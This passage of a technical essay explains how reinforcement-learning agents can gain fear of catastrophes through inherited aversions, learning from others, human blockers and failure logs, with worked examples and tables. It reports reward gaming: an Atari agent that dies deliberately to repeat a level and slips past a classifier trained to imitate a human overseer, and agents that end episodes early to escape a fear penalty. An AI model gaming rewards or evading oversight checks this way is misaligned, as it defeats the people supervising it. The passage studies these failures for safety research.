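A reflex protects an agent from its first step onward, but a designer has to write the rule. Animals inherit some of their caution. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, note that the real world contains many permanently damaging states that people and animals learn to avoid without having to experience them. An artificial agent can also start life with an aversion, which a search over many simulated lives can find without a designer writing it.

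### Three forms of inherited fear

An agent can inherit a fixed response, a starting value or an internal reward. A fixed response, such as backing away from any drop, works like a reflex layer. The withdrawal actions in PAL, which Mahajan and colleagues pretrained as a stand-in for evolution, are also fixed responses. A starting value is an estimate the agent holds before it learns anything. An internal reward is a signal the agent produces itself, such as a loss of 4 points whenever it reaches the ledge.

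| Inherited at the ledge | On the first visit | After many safe crossings | Best route for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response: turn back | Turns back | Never crosses | Long |
| Starting value of −20 for stepping forward | Turns back, unless it explores at random | Aversion gone | Short |
| Internal loss of 4 for reaching the ledge | Feels the loss and starts to learn from it | Aversion unchanged | Long |

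The internal loss lowers the short route's value from 5.1 to 1.1, below the long route's 2 points. The agent can learn from this loss before it ever falls, although the loss doesn't stop it on its first visit.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and turning back is worth 0, because the agent would then take the long route. The starting value of −20 takes about 13 crossings to wear off. Surprisingly, falls also speed this up, because their learning target of −1 is far above −20. If the agent can learn from a first fall at all, its estimate rises to −18.1 and its aversion weakens.

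Martin Seligman proposed in 1971 that evolution has made some fears, which psychologists call prepared fears, unusually easy to learn. This would explain why phobias of snakes and heights are common and phobias of cars are rare. In an agent, a prepared fear would be a higher learning rate for certain cues. If a bad experience gives a reward of −20, a learning rate of 0.5 lowers an estimate of zero to −10 after one experience, while a rate of 0.05 lowers it only to −1. A prepared fear still has to be learned, though an animal can learn it by watching another animal.

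Brains may combine several of these forms. In 2018, Menegas and colleagues found that dopamine neurons projecting to the tail of the striatum in mice responded to new and intense stimuli but did not track the value of rewards. Mice without these neurons still retreated from a new object at first but avoided it less afterward. Neither the first retreat, which resembles a fixed response, nor the dopamine signal, which resembles an internal reward that teaches the animal to stay away, requires the object to have done any harm.

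### Shaping and starting values

Engineers often add extra rewards to guide a learner, a practice known as reward shaping. A careless bonus can change which policy is best. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to prevent this. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every move from *s* to *s′*. Over an episode these terms cancel, apart from the potentials of the first and last states. If every final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(start) remains. It is the same for all routes, so the ranking of policies stays as it was.

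Suppose the ledge has a potential of −20 and every other state has 0. The agent then loses an extra 20 points when it moves onto the ledge and regains them on its next move, whether it crosses, turns back or falls. The short route is still worth 5.1 and the long route 2, and no other choice of potentials would make the long route optimal. Giving the fall itself a potential of −40 would take away points that the agent never regains, but it would break the rule about final states and be equivalent to a penalty of 40 for falling.

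Wiewiora proved in 2003 that this kind of shaping is equivalent to a choice of starting values. Given the same experience, a Q-learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose estimates in each state start higher by Φ(s). The two also choose actions in the same way, as long as their choices depend only on the differences between estimates. A potential of −20 at the ledge therefore lowers the starting values of stepping forward and turning back equally, which discourages the agent from going there but doesn't favor either action once it arrives. The starting value in the table above is more specific because it applies to one action.

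Starting values are most useful when the reward already makes the danger unattractive. With a penalty of 40 for a fall, the short route is worth 1.1 and the long route 2. An agent that starts with these values as its estimates takes the long route on its first trip and has no reason to switch. An agent whose estimates start at zero may have to fall before it learns that the short route is worse. Good starting values thus spare the agent the disasters it would otherwise learn from, but they can't replace the penalty.

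### Choosing a reward by its results

An internal reward is free to change which policy is best, so it needs more careful choice. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the choice as an optimisation problem. They separate the reward that an agent learns from and the measure by which someone judges its life. They call this measure fitness, F. In nature it would reflect survival and reproduction, and an engineer can use any goal. The optimal reward is the one that leads a given learner A to the highest average fitness:

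$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

To score a candidate reward r from the set 𝓡, we draw an environment E from the distribution P and run the learner in it with that reward. F maps the history h of the learner's whole lifetime to a number. The candidate's score is the average of these numbers over many environments.

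In the ledge example, the optimal reward can include a fear of the ledge even though F contains no such penalty. Suppose that a fall is fatal, that an agent can make up to 100 trips, and that F is the total number of points it collects in its life. An agent that always takes the short route makes ten trips on average and collects about 51 points, while one that always takes the long route collects 200. But a Q-learner that maximises the return of each trip prefers the short route, and it can't learn from a fall because the fall kills it. An internal penalty of more than 3.1 for reaching the ledge corrects this preference, though the agent still visits the ledge a few times early on. Whether the fear is useful also depends on how long the agent can live. If it could make no more than 23 trips, always taking the short route would score higher than always taking the long one.

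Singh and colleagues ran a similar search in a task about hunger and thirst. The agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another, and these corners vary between environments. Each time step without hunger adds 1 to the agent's fitness, but eating relieves hunger for only one step. Drinking adds no fitness, but the agent can't eat while thirsty, and after it drinks, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

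The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions by having a Q-learner use each one over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned one number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. The difference of 0.04 acts as a penalty for thirst, although thirst does not directly affect fitness. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone included such a penalty. When the penalty was too large, the agent kept drinking and ate too little.

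The experiment also shows that an inherited reward can include what stays the same across environments. Thirst always prevents eating, so the reward can include it, but the position of the water changes, so each agent has to learn it. By the same logic, evolution could supply a fear of heights in general, but not a fear of one particular ledge. However, the agent can't die of thirst in this task and can try again without limit, so the result doesn't show that a search finds good aversions to fatal dangers.

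### Aversions that compensate for a limited learner

A perfect learner could use the designer's own measure as its reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a different internal reward helps because real learners are limited, for example in how far ahead they plan or in what their models can represent. In one of their experiments, an agent searched for worms in a small maze. An internal reward for actions it had not tried recently helped most when the agent could plan a moderate number of steps ahead. The reward made no difference to an agent that couldn't plan at all, or to one that could plan the 8 steps needed to reach any worm.

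Better learners may still need innate fears. Sorg and colleagues define an unlimited agent as the best possible rule for turning past experience into actions, so it already behaves as well as its environment allows. An agent with enormous computing power that knows nothing about falling is still limited by this definition.

Their Dark Room experiment comes closest to fear. The agent lives on a small grid where worms appear alternately in the two right-hand corners. The direct path between these corners leads through a dark room of two squares, which the agent's location sensor can't distinguish. The agent's model therefore predicts that it will sometimes enter the room on one side and leave on the other. When rewarded only for eating, the agent keeps entering and leaving on the same side.

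The researchers then searched for the best combination of three signals:

$$r = \beta_E\,\phi_E + \beta_\delta\,\phi_\delta + \beta_n\,\phi_n$$

Here φ_E is 1 when the agent has just eaten, φ_δ measures recent errors in its model at that place, and φ_n is larger for actions it has rarely tried. The best weights were 0.267, −0.963 and 0.047. The large negative weight on φ_δ makes the agent avoid places it can't model, so it goes around the dark room. In a second environment, called Windy, a fan blows the agent away from the worm in a way its model also can't represent.

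| Internal reward | Worms per step, Dark Room | Worms per step, Windy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Eating only | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Best agent that goes the long way round | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The aversion raised performance more than sixfold in the Dark Room. It also worked almost as well in the environment it had not been chosen for, presumably because it depends on the agent's own errors and not on darkness or wind.

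In his dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) compares this punishment for entering poorly modelled situations to anxiety. In another of his examples, an agent that tracks its uncertainty correctly but lacks the computing power to plan with it explores efficiently if it is rewarded for visiting uncertain places. An agent should therefore be rewarded for entering uncertain situations if it can learn more about them, but punished if its model will stay wrong. Sorg uses such cases to distinguish optimal rewards from shaping rewards, which designers usually derive from the task without considering the learner. For some agents, even the best shaping reward works less well than the optimal reward.

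The uncertainty term σ̂ in SAGE, the driving system, mostly reflects randomness. The model-error signal avoids this problem because the Dark Room agent's errors average out to zero when its model is correct, even if its movements fail at random. For the same reason, the signal would not protect an agent at the ledge for long. Once the agent's model includes the correct risk of 0.1, its anxiety disappears and it crosses. An agent therefore needs separate signals for fear of the unknown and fear of a known danger.

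### Evaluations that evolve

In the reward searches, a researcher defined fitness and ranked the candidates. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, instead asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Their agents lived in a simulated world with plants, trees, walls and carnivores. Each agent inherited two small neural networks, an action network that chose its moves and an evaluation network that rated how good its situation was. The action network changed during the agent's life, but the evaluation network stayed fixed, so it served as the agent's inborn likes and dislikes.

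The evaluation network makes it possible to fear a carnivore before the first bite:

1. The agent sees a carnivore some distance away, and the evaluation network scores the situation at, say, 0.7.
2. The agent steps towards it, and the score falls to 0.2.
3. The difference, −0.5, acts as a punishment. The action network becomes less likely to make that move in that situation, and repeats the lesson up to 20 times or until it produces a different move.

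An agent that inherits the opposite evaluation learns to approach carnivores. It is more likely to die before it reproduces, so its evaluation network becomes rarer.

Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were more successful at producing surviving populations than either was alone. They reported no statistical tests and too few details to repeat the experiment exactly. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, therefore rebuilt the world with their own settings and ran 4,000 trials of each strategy. Each trial ended when all agents were dead or after 2,000 steps.

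| Strategy, with neural networks | Mean survival of the population, in steps | Still alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 | 8.7% |
| Evolution only | 836.9 | 2.3% |
| Fixed random networks | 905.4 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 863.8 | 3.3% |

Combining evolution and learning did best again, and with so many trials its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But the lead over learning alone was only about 6%, and evolution without learning did worse than moving at random. The 2,000-step limit may be part of the reason, since it allows few generations of selection.

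The design of the learner mattered more than inheritance. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of weighted rules, populations that learned but inherited nothing lasted 1,149.1 steps, longer than neural populations with both learning and evolution. Adding evolution to the rule-based learners raised this to 1,277.1 steps. The study measures only overall survival, so it doesn't separate gains from avoiding carnivores from gains from finding food. Each carnivore attack took only a tenth of an agent's full health, so agents could learn from injuries as well as from inherited fear.

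### The price of inherited knowledge

An inborn fear can protect an individual from a danger it has never met because others have already died from that danger. In the ledge example, take a population of 1,000 agents that can each make up to 100 trips, and suppose that one of them is born with a fear of the ledge. It collects 200 points, while the others collect about 51 each. If agents leave offspring in proportion to their points, and the population stays at 1,000, fearful agents make up more than 99% of it after nine generations. By then, about 5,500 agents have fallen to their deaths. An agent that could survive its falls would learn the same risk from a few dozen of them. Selection needs many more because each death only removes one set of genes, whatever the cause, and passes on no details of what happened.

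For artificial agents, most of these deaths can take place in a simulator. More than 29,000 populations died out in Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's experiments, counting those with rule-based agents, and this used only computing time. Such simulations are also getting larger. Mazloumi, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2025) evolve populations of more than 60,000 agents that have no explicit rewards or goals, only reproduction, mutation and selection. A designer can copy an aversion evolved in simulation into any number of robots without any of them having to fall. This is a strong reply to the objection that someone must always suffer first.

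Innate aversions spare an agent from learning through its own losses only if the search for its reward function happens somewhere harmless. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method that improves the internal reward step by step during the agent's lifetime. This takes much less computation than trying thousands of reward functions from scratch, but an agent that adjusts its fears this way has to learn from its own losses again.

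The simulator also has to contain the danger. A search can find that an indirect signal such as thirst is worth avoiding, which a designer might have missed, but it can't find an aversion to falling if the simulator has no drops. The result depends on the measure of success too. Sorg gives the example of a self-driving car that is rewarded for arriving and punished for crashing. The car may drive on the shoulder because the reward doesn't penalize it, and nothing in that measure would lead a search to add an aversion to the shoulder.

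Animals have the same problem with dangers their ancestors never met. A person may be terrified of a harmless snake but feel nothing beside a busy road. Outdated fears cause the opposite error by making an agent avoid something that is no longer dangerous. How long the fear lasts depends on how it is represented in the agent. If someone builds a railing along the ledge, an agent with a low starting value can lose its fear after some exploratory crossings, but an agent with a fixed internal loss will keep taking the long route even if it knows about the railing.

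A more general aversion, such as one to novelty or to errors in the agent's own model, protects against some dangers that nobody anticipated. The transfer from the Dark Room to the Windy environment is a small example. But such an aversion helps only when the new danger is unfamiliar or hard to predict. A robot that has learned to cross wooden floors may not recognize a rotten one as different, and its model will make no errors until the boards break.

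## Learning fear from others

An agent can learn from another agent's fall about a danger that neither its inherited fears nor its own model covered. Psychologists call it vicarious conditioning when an observer acquires a fear, or an attraction, by watching another individual and the outcome that individual signals. Engineers have copied this process in agents that memorise a few short demonstrations of danger. They have also used others' experience by, for example, letting a person block an agent's worst actions or training the agent on records of failures.

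### Monkeys, snakes and flowers

In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) showed laboratory-reared monkeys videotapes of other monkeys that were intensely frightened. They had edited the tapes so that the same frightened behaviour seemed to be a reaction to a toy snake in one version and to artificial flowers in another. To measure fear, they put the object in an open box between the observer and some food, which a frightened monkey would not reach for. After 12 sessions, the observers feared toy snakes but not flowers. In a second experiment, observers learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

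In an earlier experiment, the monkeys learned about as quickly from videotaped flowers as from videotaped snakes when these signalled food. The difference in how they learned fear therefore fits the theory of prepared fears, and it protects a monkey from picking up a pointless fear from a nervous companion. One of the frightened monkeys on the tapes had itself learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey, so a fear can spread through a group without any monkey being bitten.

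Mineka and Cook also found that one session was enough to produce a significant fear of snakes. Every observer became distressed when it first watched a frightened monkey, but observers that couldn't see the snake stopped reacting in later sessions. According to *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations*, monkeys that first watched a calm companion near a snake later learned little or no fear from a frightened one.

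*Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans* describes a typical human experiment, in which participants watch a video where something unpleasant follows one cue but not another, then face both cues themselves. Olsson and Phelps compared this kind of learning with direct experience and verbal warnings. *Social modulation of decision-making* reports that people who had learned by experience or observation reacted even to cues they could not consciously see, while people who had only heard a warning reacted only to visible ones.

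Fear learned from others also affects what people choose. *Social threat learning transfers to decision making in humans* (Lindström, Golkar and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments, with 120 participants in total, in which both observation and verbal warnings strongly influenced later decisions. The paper calls this influence "surprisingly inflexible". *The Transfer of Social Threat Learning to Decision Making* (Selbing, Sandberg and colleagues) reports that it is robust to extinction, in which a cue repeatedly appears without harm.

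### From single images to short sequences

The first artificial version learned from single images. Sanchez, Sahin and Heard (2024), in *Fear based Intrinsic Reward as a Barrier Function for Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained a memory network on views of an empty grid room, some of which they had marked to be avoided. The agent then learned in four other grid worlds, with a penalty that increased the more its current view resembled the memorised "phobia".

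High accuracy on the training views did not guarantee that the fear would carry over to other worlds. In a world with moving obstacles, memory networks with 68% to 95% accuracy made the agent avoid the marked kind of view. One with 100% accuracy did not, probably because it had learned details specific to the training room. In a lava world that looked less like that room, a network with 72% accuracy worked, but networks with 80% and 100% failed. In another lava world, a network with 100% accuracy succeeded. These were individual runs, so they don't establish a best accuracy.

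A fear of single images is also too crude for many tasks. A self-driving car that feared the sight of other vehicles would try to avoid them altogether, when it needs to drive safely among them. Sanchez and colleagues therefore switched in 2025 to sequences of three observations, which can show a movement towards danger. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to positive examples. Both versions follow four steps that psychologists use to describe learning by observation:

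1. **Attention.** The agent receives a short sequence of another agent's observations and a value, *v*, which is negative for danger. It doesn't need the other agent's actions, policy or rewards. An encoder, a type of neural network, turns the sequence into a list of numbers.
2. **Retention.** The system stores the encoded sequences in an external memory and learns to tell the classes of behaviour apart. The researchers then freeze the encoder and the memory.
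3. **Reproduction.** As the agent acts, the same encoder processes its own last few observations. The system compares the result with its memory and estimates the probability, *p*, that the agent is repeating a demonstrated behaviour.
4. **Reinforcement.** If *p* exceeds a threshold θ, the system adds *v* times *p* to the agent's reward.

With several classes of behaviour ω, the total reward is

$$\bar r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\omega} \mathbf{1}[p_\omega > \theta]\; v_\omega\, p_\omega,$$

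where α sets the strength of the borrowed reward. The indicator **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With α = 1, v = −1 and θ = 0.6, the agent loses 0.8 points when p is 0.8 and nothing when p is 0.5. An ordinary PPO learner then trains on this total. The 2026 version also has a trust coefficient between 0 and 1 for unreliable demonstrators, but the researchers set it to 1 throughout, like a young child's trust in a parent.

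The memory may matter less than the description suggests. When the system looks something up, it weights each stored item by

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf e,\, \mathbf m_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(\mathbf e,\, \mathbf m_j)}},$$

where **e** encodes the agent's current behaviour, **m**ᵢ is a stored item, and the cosine measures their similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. The memory has 128 slots. Even if one item matched perfectly and the other 127 were exact opposites, the match would get a weight of only 0.055. The lookup therefore returns something close to an average of the whole memory. The final classifier also sees **e** directly, so it probably works more like an ordinary danger classifier than like an animal remembering a particular fright.

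### Longer lives on the sidewalk

The main test was Sidewalk, a simulated walkway where the agent has to reach a goal with a limited view of its surroundings. Stepping off the walkway ends the episode with no reward or penalty. Episodes last at most 150 steps. The researchers used 26 demonstrations per class in the 2026 experiments and trained each agent for 1,000 episodes. The table shows averages for the last 200 episodes over five runs, for agents that received both the task reward and the borrowed fear.

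| Method | Steps per episode | Fear penalty per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 116.88 ± 4.16 | 0 |
| Fear of single images, no threshold | 44.30 ± 28.71 | −21.81 |
| Fear of sequences, θ = 0.25 | 126.38 ± 14.86 | −5.71 |
| Fear of sequences, θ = 0.60 | 142.16 ± 7.72 | −1.43 |
| Fear of sequences, θ = 0.95 | 133.80 ± 12.46 | −1.84 |

At a threshold of 0.60, the agent lasted about 25 steps longer than plain PPO, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). The improvement at 0.25 was not significant. An agent that learned from fear alone, without the task reward, did almost as well at 0.60, lasting 139.96 steps.

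However, the task reward stayed near zero for every method, so the agents survived without reaching the goal. An agent that turned in place for the whole episode would score a perfect 150. For comparison, Sanchez and colleagues mention an earlier method that averaged a reward of 0.769 in Sidewalk, but it started from an already optimal policy.

Agents that learned fear from others also kept dying. With a limit of 150 steps, their average episode length of 142.16 means that at least 5% of episodes ended early. Since agents hardly ever reached the goal, nearly all of these episodes must have ended with the agent off the walkway, which amounts to at least ten deaths per run in the last 200 episodes. For plain PPO, at least 22% of episodes ended early by the same calculation. Learning fear from others therefore made death much rarer, but the agent was still far from being able to learn within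 a single life.

### Why constant fear made agents die sooner

Without a threshold, fear shortened the agent's life by more than half. Its view always resembled the feared images to some degree, so it lost points at every step. Dying carried no penalty and stopped the losses. Sanchez and colleagues compare this constant penalty to a living cost.

The effect is strong because the fear penalty is large. A loss of 21.81 points over 44.30 steps is about 0.49 points per step, and the 2025 results give the same rate. The goal is worth at most 1 point, which offsets only two steps of this penalty. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stayed on the walkway for all 150 steps would lose about 38 points, while one that stepped off after five would lose only 2.4. An agent that maximises reward should therefore step off as soon as it can. Staying would be worthwhile only if death carried a penalty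 of about 38 points, but this environment does not penalise death.

The threshold removes most of this penalty by setting weak resemblances to zero. With a threshold of 0.60, the penalty was only about 0.01 points per step, so the agent could escape fear by moving away from the edge instead of by dying. Intrinsic fear partly protects against agents dying to escape fear, because it subtracts the full fear factor when an episode ends in a catastrophe.

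### Fear and attraction on a racetrack

The second test used a version of CarRacing modified so that touching the grass around the track ended the episode without feedback. The car earned task reward for each new piece of track it covered. Negative demonstrations showed a car turning towards the grass, and positive ones showed it in the middle of its lane. The last column of the table gives the average borrowed reward divided by the average number of steps.

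| Method | Steps per episode | Task reward | Borrowed reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 33.27 | 4.66 | 0 |
| Fear of single images, no threshold | 24.38 | 2.93 | −0.27 |
| Negative examples, θ = 0.20 | 24.28 | 2.53 | −0.13 |
| Negative examples, θ = 0.60 | 18.43 | 1.92 | −0.30 |
| Negative examples, θ = 0.90 | 24.79 | 2.83 | −0.17 |
| Positive examples, θ = 0.20 | 81.33 | 1.65 | +0.57 |
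| Positive examples, θ = 0.60 | 83.20 | 2.05 | +0.47 |
| Positive examples, θ = 0.90 | 88.45 | 1.36 | +0.53 |

Fear made the car crash sooner at every threshold. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that avoidance is the wrong thing to learn in a task where the car has to stay on the track, close to its edges. But the car died without feedback when it touched the grass, which is the kind of danger they designed the method to prevent. A simpler explanation is that fear again acted as a penalty for staying alive. The edge of the track is nearly always in view, so the car was penalized much of the time, and crashing ended the penalty.

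Conversely, the positive examples may have succeeded because the car gained about half a point for each step it survived, which gave it a reason to stay alive whatever the demonstrations showed. The researchers did not compare this car with one that received a constant bonus of 0.5 per step, which would have shown how much the demonstrations contributed. Combining positive and negative examples gave between 57 and 79 steps, with large differences between runs.

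As the agent lived longer, its task reward also fell, from 4.66 to 1.36 at the highest threshold. The researchers attribute this to careful driving in the middle of the lane. But an agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so a small reward at every step can outweigh a large one that is rare. This can happen even when the largest task reward exceeds the largest borrowed one, although the researchers expect the task reward to prevail in that case. At the highest threshold, the borrowed rewards added up to 34 times the task reward.

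### Two opposite accounts of the threshold

The two papers give opposite accounts of what the threshold does. In 2025, Sanchez and colleagues wrote that a low threshold punishes any behaviour that resembles the demonstration, while a high one punishes only close copies. They compared the agent with a low threshold to a person with generalised anxiety disorder, who sees danger everywhere. In 2026, Sanchez and colleagues attributed the weak results at 0.25 to a classifier that "activates too infrequently", and the poor runs at 0.95 to a threshold that fires on almost every observation.

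The formula supports the 2025 account. Any probability above 0.95 is also above 0.25, so for the same behaviour a low threshold must lead to punishment at least as often as a high one. With two classes, a threshold of 0.25 leads to punishment even when the network assigns a 70% probability to the behaviour being safe. Another passage in the 2026 paper is also consistent with the 2025 account, describing a higher threshold as requiring more confidence before fear begins.

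The later explanation was probably an attempt to make sense of a strange result. Among agents that learned from fear alone, those with a threshold of 0.95 lost 16.49 points per episode, compared with 2.09 at 0.25. Early in training, the agents at 0.95 lost 60 to 95 points per episode, or at least 0.4 points per step. An untrained agent with a lower threshold should have lost at least as much, unless its memory network was different. Only one or two of the five runs at 0.95 failed badly. In those runs, the memory network may have predicted danger everywhere with near certainty, in which case no threshold would have helped. Luck in training the memory network may therefore have mattered more than the threshold.

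The 2025 account also doesn't fully explain its own results. It predicts the longest episodes at a low threshold, but agents at 0.60 lasted an average of 135.42 steps and those at 0.25 only 128.70. It attributes the difference to the agents at 0.25 reaching the goal more often, which ends an episode early. However, their average task reward was only about 0.001, and so few successes could have shortened the average episode by at most a quarter of a step. A designer would have to find a good threshold by trial and error, and in the real world each trial could involve deaths.

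### A fear that cannot be unlearned

Because the memory is frozen, the agent can't unlearn a fear it learned from others, even if someone puts up a railing at the ledge. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They expect a strong enough task reward to outweigh the fear eventually, but the penalty would continue and could still interfere with PPO's learning.

Permanence also has an advantage, since the agent can't forget the danger as a deep Q-network does. One compromise follows the example of the monkeys that had watched a calm companion. A designer who knew about the railing could add demonstrations of safe crossings and retrain the memory, so that the agent learned from others what is safe as well as what is dangerous. This would work only if the encoder could distinguish a ledge with a railing from one without.

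### A person who blocks, and a classifier that imitates

A person can teach an agent about danger in advance through demonstrations, or step in when the danger arises. Saunders and colleagues tested the second approach in three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for each attempt. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and permanently took over, with the game running at full speed.

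The researchers suggest starting with a very low threshold for blocking, which causes many false alarms, and raising it until the agent can learn the game. As in Sanchez and colleagues (2025), a lower threshold makes the agent more cautious.

In Pong, the agent mastered the game without entering the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. It also caused no catastrophes in Space Invaders, where it had to avoid shooting its own defensive barriers. Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also stopped other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

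Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but dying at the right moment let the agent repeat that level and score more points than it could on the next. The first Blocker worked well until, after 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker didn't intervene, probably because its training data contained nothing similar, and deaths rose almost to the level of an unsupervised agent.

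The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker cut deaths from one every 200 frames without supervision to one every 10,000, but did not eliminate them. The same weakness could affect a frozen fear memory, because an agent that gets more reward by taking risks has an incentive to find dangers that don't look like the demonstrations.

Supervision also takes a lot of time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

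$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where t_human is the time a person needs per observation, ρ the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N_cat the number of attempts the classifier needs to see. In Pong, this gives 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. If it had been that careful from the start, labelling would have taken about 110 days. A careful agent is therefore much more expensive to supervise than a reckless one. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, the researchers estimate at least a year.

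The experiments included only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, unlike a crash in a car already going too fast to stop in time. The person also needs enough time to react, which rules out many high-speed tasks.

Later methods learn more from each intervention. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a system by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy learned from human demonstrations. The agent then learns from what that policy does. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two newer methods for robots. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the person's correction doesn't have to be close to perfect. HIL-SERL stores corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience. Both methods need a person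 to decide when to intervene. *UniIntervene++* gives this job to a second agent, which learns alongside the robot's policy, and keeps the person as a backup.

Another approach uses people's bodily reactions instead of their decisions. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) trained a reward function on pulse measurements, which reflect the body's stress response. A driver may become nervous before losing control, so *Visceral Machines* argues that such a signal can warn an agent earlier than a penalty for the collision. However, if the signal never fell to zero and crashing carried no penalty, it could penalize the agent for every step it survived and so encourage it to crash early.

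### Records of failures

The most direct way to learn from other agents' experience is to train on a record of what they did and what happened to them. This record can fill the danger buffer of intrinsic fear or train a safety critic, as the staged collisions did in Recovery RL. A critic that scores actions requires data on which actions the other agents took, whereas the method of Sanchez and colleagues does not.

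A log that includes successes as well as failures shows how likely failure is. The 26 negative demonstrations in Sidewalk all signalled danger, and they would have looked the same whether stepping towards the edge was fatal one time in ten or one time in a thousand. A log of 1,000 ledge crossings would contain about 100 falls in the first case and about one in the second, so an agent could learn to take the small risk and avoid the large one.

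But a log must be very long to capture rare disasters. If the risk of a fall is one in ten, 30 recorded crossings have a 96% chance of including at least one. If it is one in a thousand, reaching 95% takes about 3,000 crossings, and a single fall is too little data to estimate the true rate well. Saunders and colleagues suggest training an agent in a simulator to seek out catastrophes, so that a person or a classifier would see many examples in a short time.

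## Learning about danger without a disaster

A learner that knows nothing about falling seems to have only one way to find out. The argument that an agent must suffer a disaster before it can avoid one has three premises:

1. Only data about catastrophes can teach an agent about catastrophes.
2. The agent has no data except its own.
3. It starts with no relevant knowledge and can't generalise from other experiences.

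If all three are true, the agent can avoid its first catastrophe only by luck. A fear module that protects it from that catastrophe must therefore make at least one of them false.

Intrinsic fear, the method of Lipton and colleagues, does not learn about danger without a disaster, because its danger buffer stays empty until the first catastrophe. The collision predictors in the driving systems have the same limit, since they also train on collisions. SAGE partly avoids it. Its uncertainty term in effect builds in the knowledge that unfamiliar situations may be dangerous, and its expert has experience that the agent lacks.

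An agent with Pavlovian fear can learn about danger from painful events it survives, without needing a catastrophe. An agent can also learn from others, through demonstrations, humans who block its dangerous actions, and records of failures. Reflexes and innate aversions give it knowledge of danger from the start.

### Counting falls

Learning about danger from experience is also slow. If the risk of falling is 0.1 per crossing, an agent first falls on its tenth crossing on average, but about 35% of agents would cross the ledge ten times without falling.

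A record of safe crossings is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low. If each crossing carries a risk p, the probability of n safe crossings in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the risk, which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Crossings without a fall | 95% upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
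| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent needs about 3,000 crossings without a fall to show that the risk of falling on each crossing is below 1 in 1,000. Even if the true risk were only 1 in 10,000, the agent would fall at least once in 26% of runs of 3,000 crossings.

Suppose again that a fall is fatal and that an agent can make at most 100 trips. Always taking the short route then earns more than the long route's 200 points only if the risk is below about 2.7%. Confirming this with 95% confidence takes 110 safe crossings, which is more than the agent can make. It could still gamble on the short route, but whether that is sensible depends on what it already believed about ledges.

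### Why a guarantee needs an assumption

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two small worlds to show that no algorithm can be safe in every world. In one world, action *a* earns 1 point per step, while action *b* leads to a trap, a state that earns nothing and the agent can never leave. In the other world, the two actions are swapped. The agent cannot know which world it is in before it acts, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

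Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that eventually perform optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so unless the environment offers near-maximal reward forever, the agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. The researchers count the second outcome as incapacitation, because an agent that could no longer destroy itself would have lost many useful abilities too. Either agent can still meet their definition of optimality, which only requires it to eventually do as well as possible from its current situation, even if that situation is a trap.

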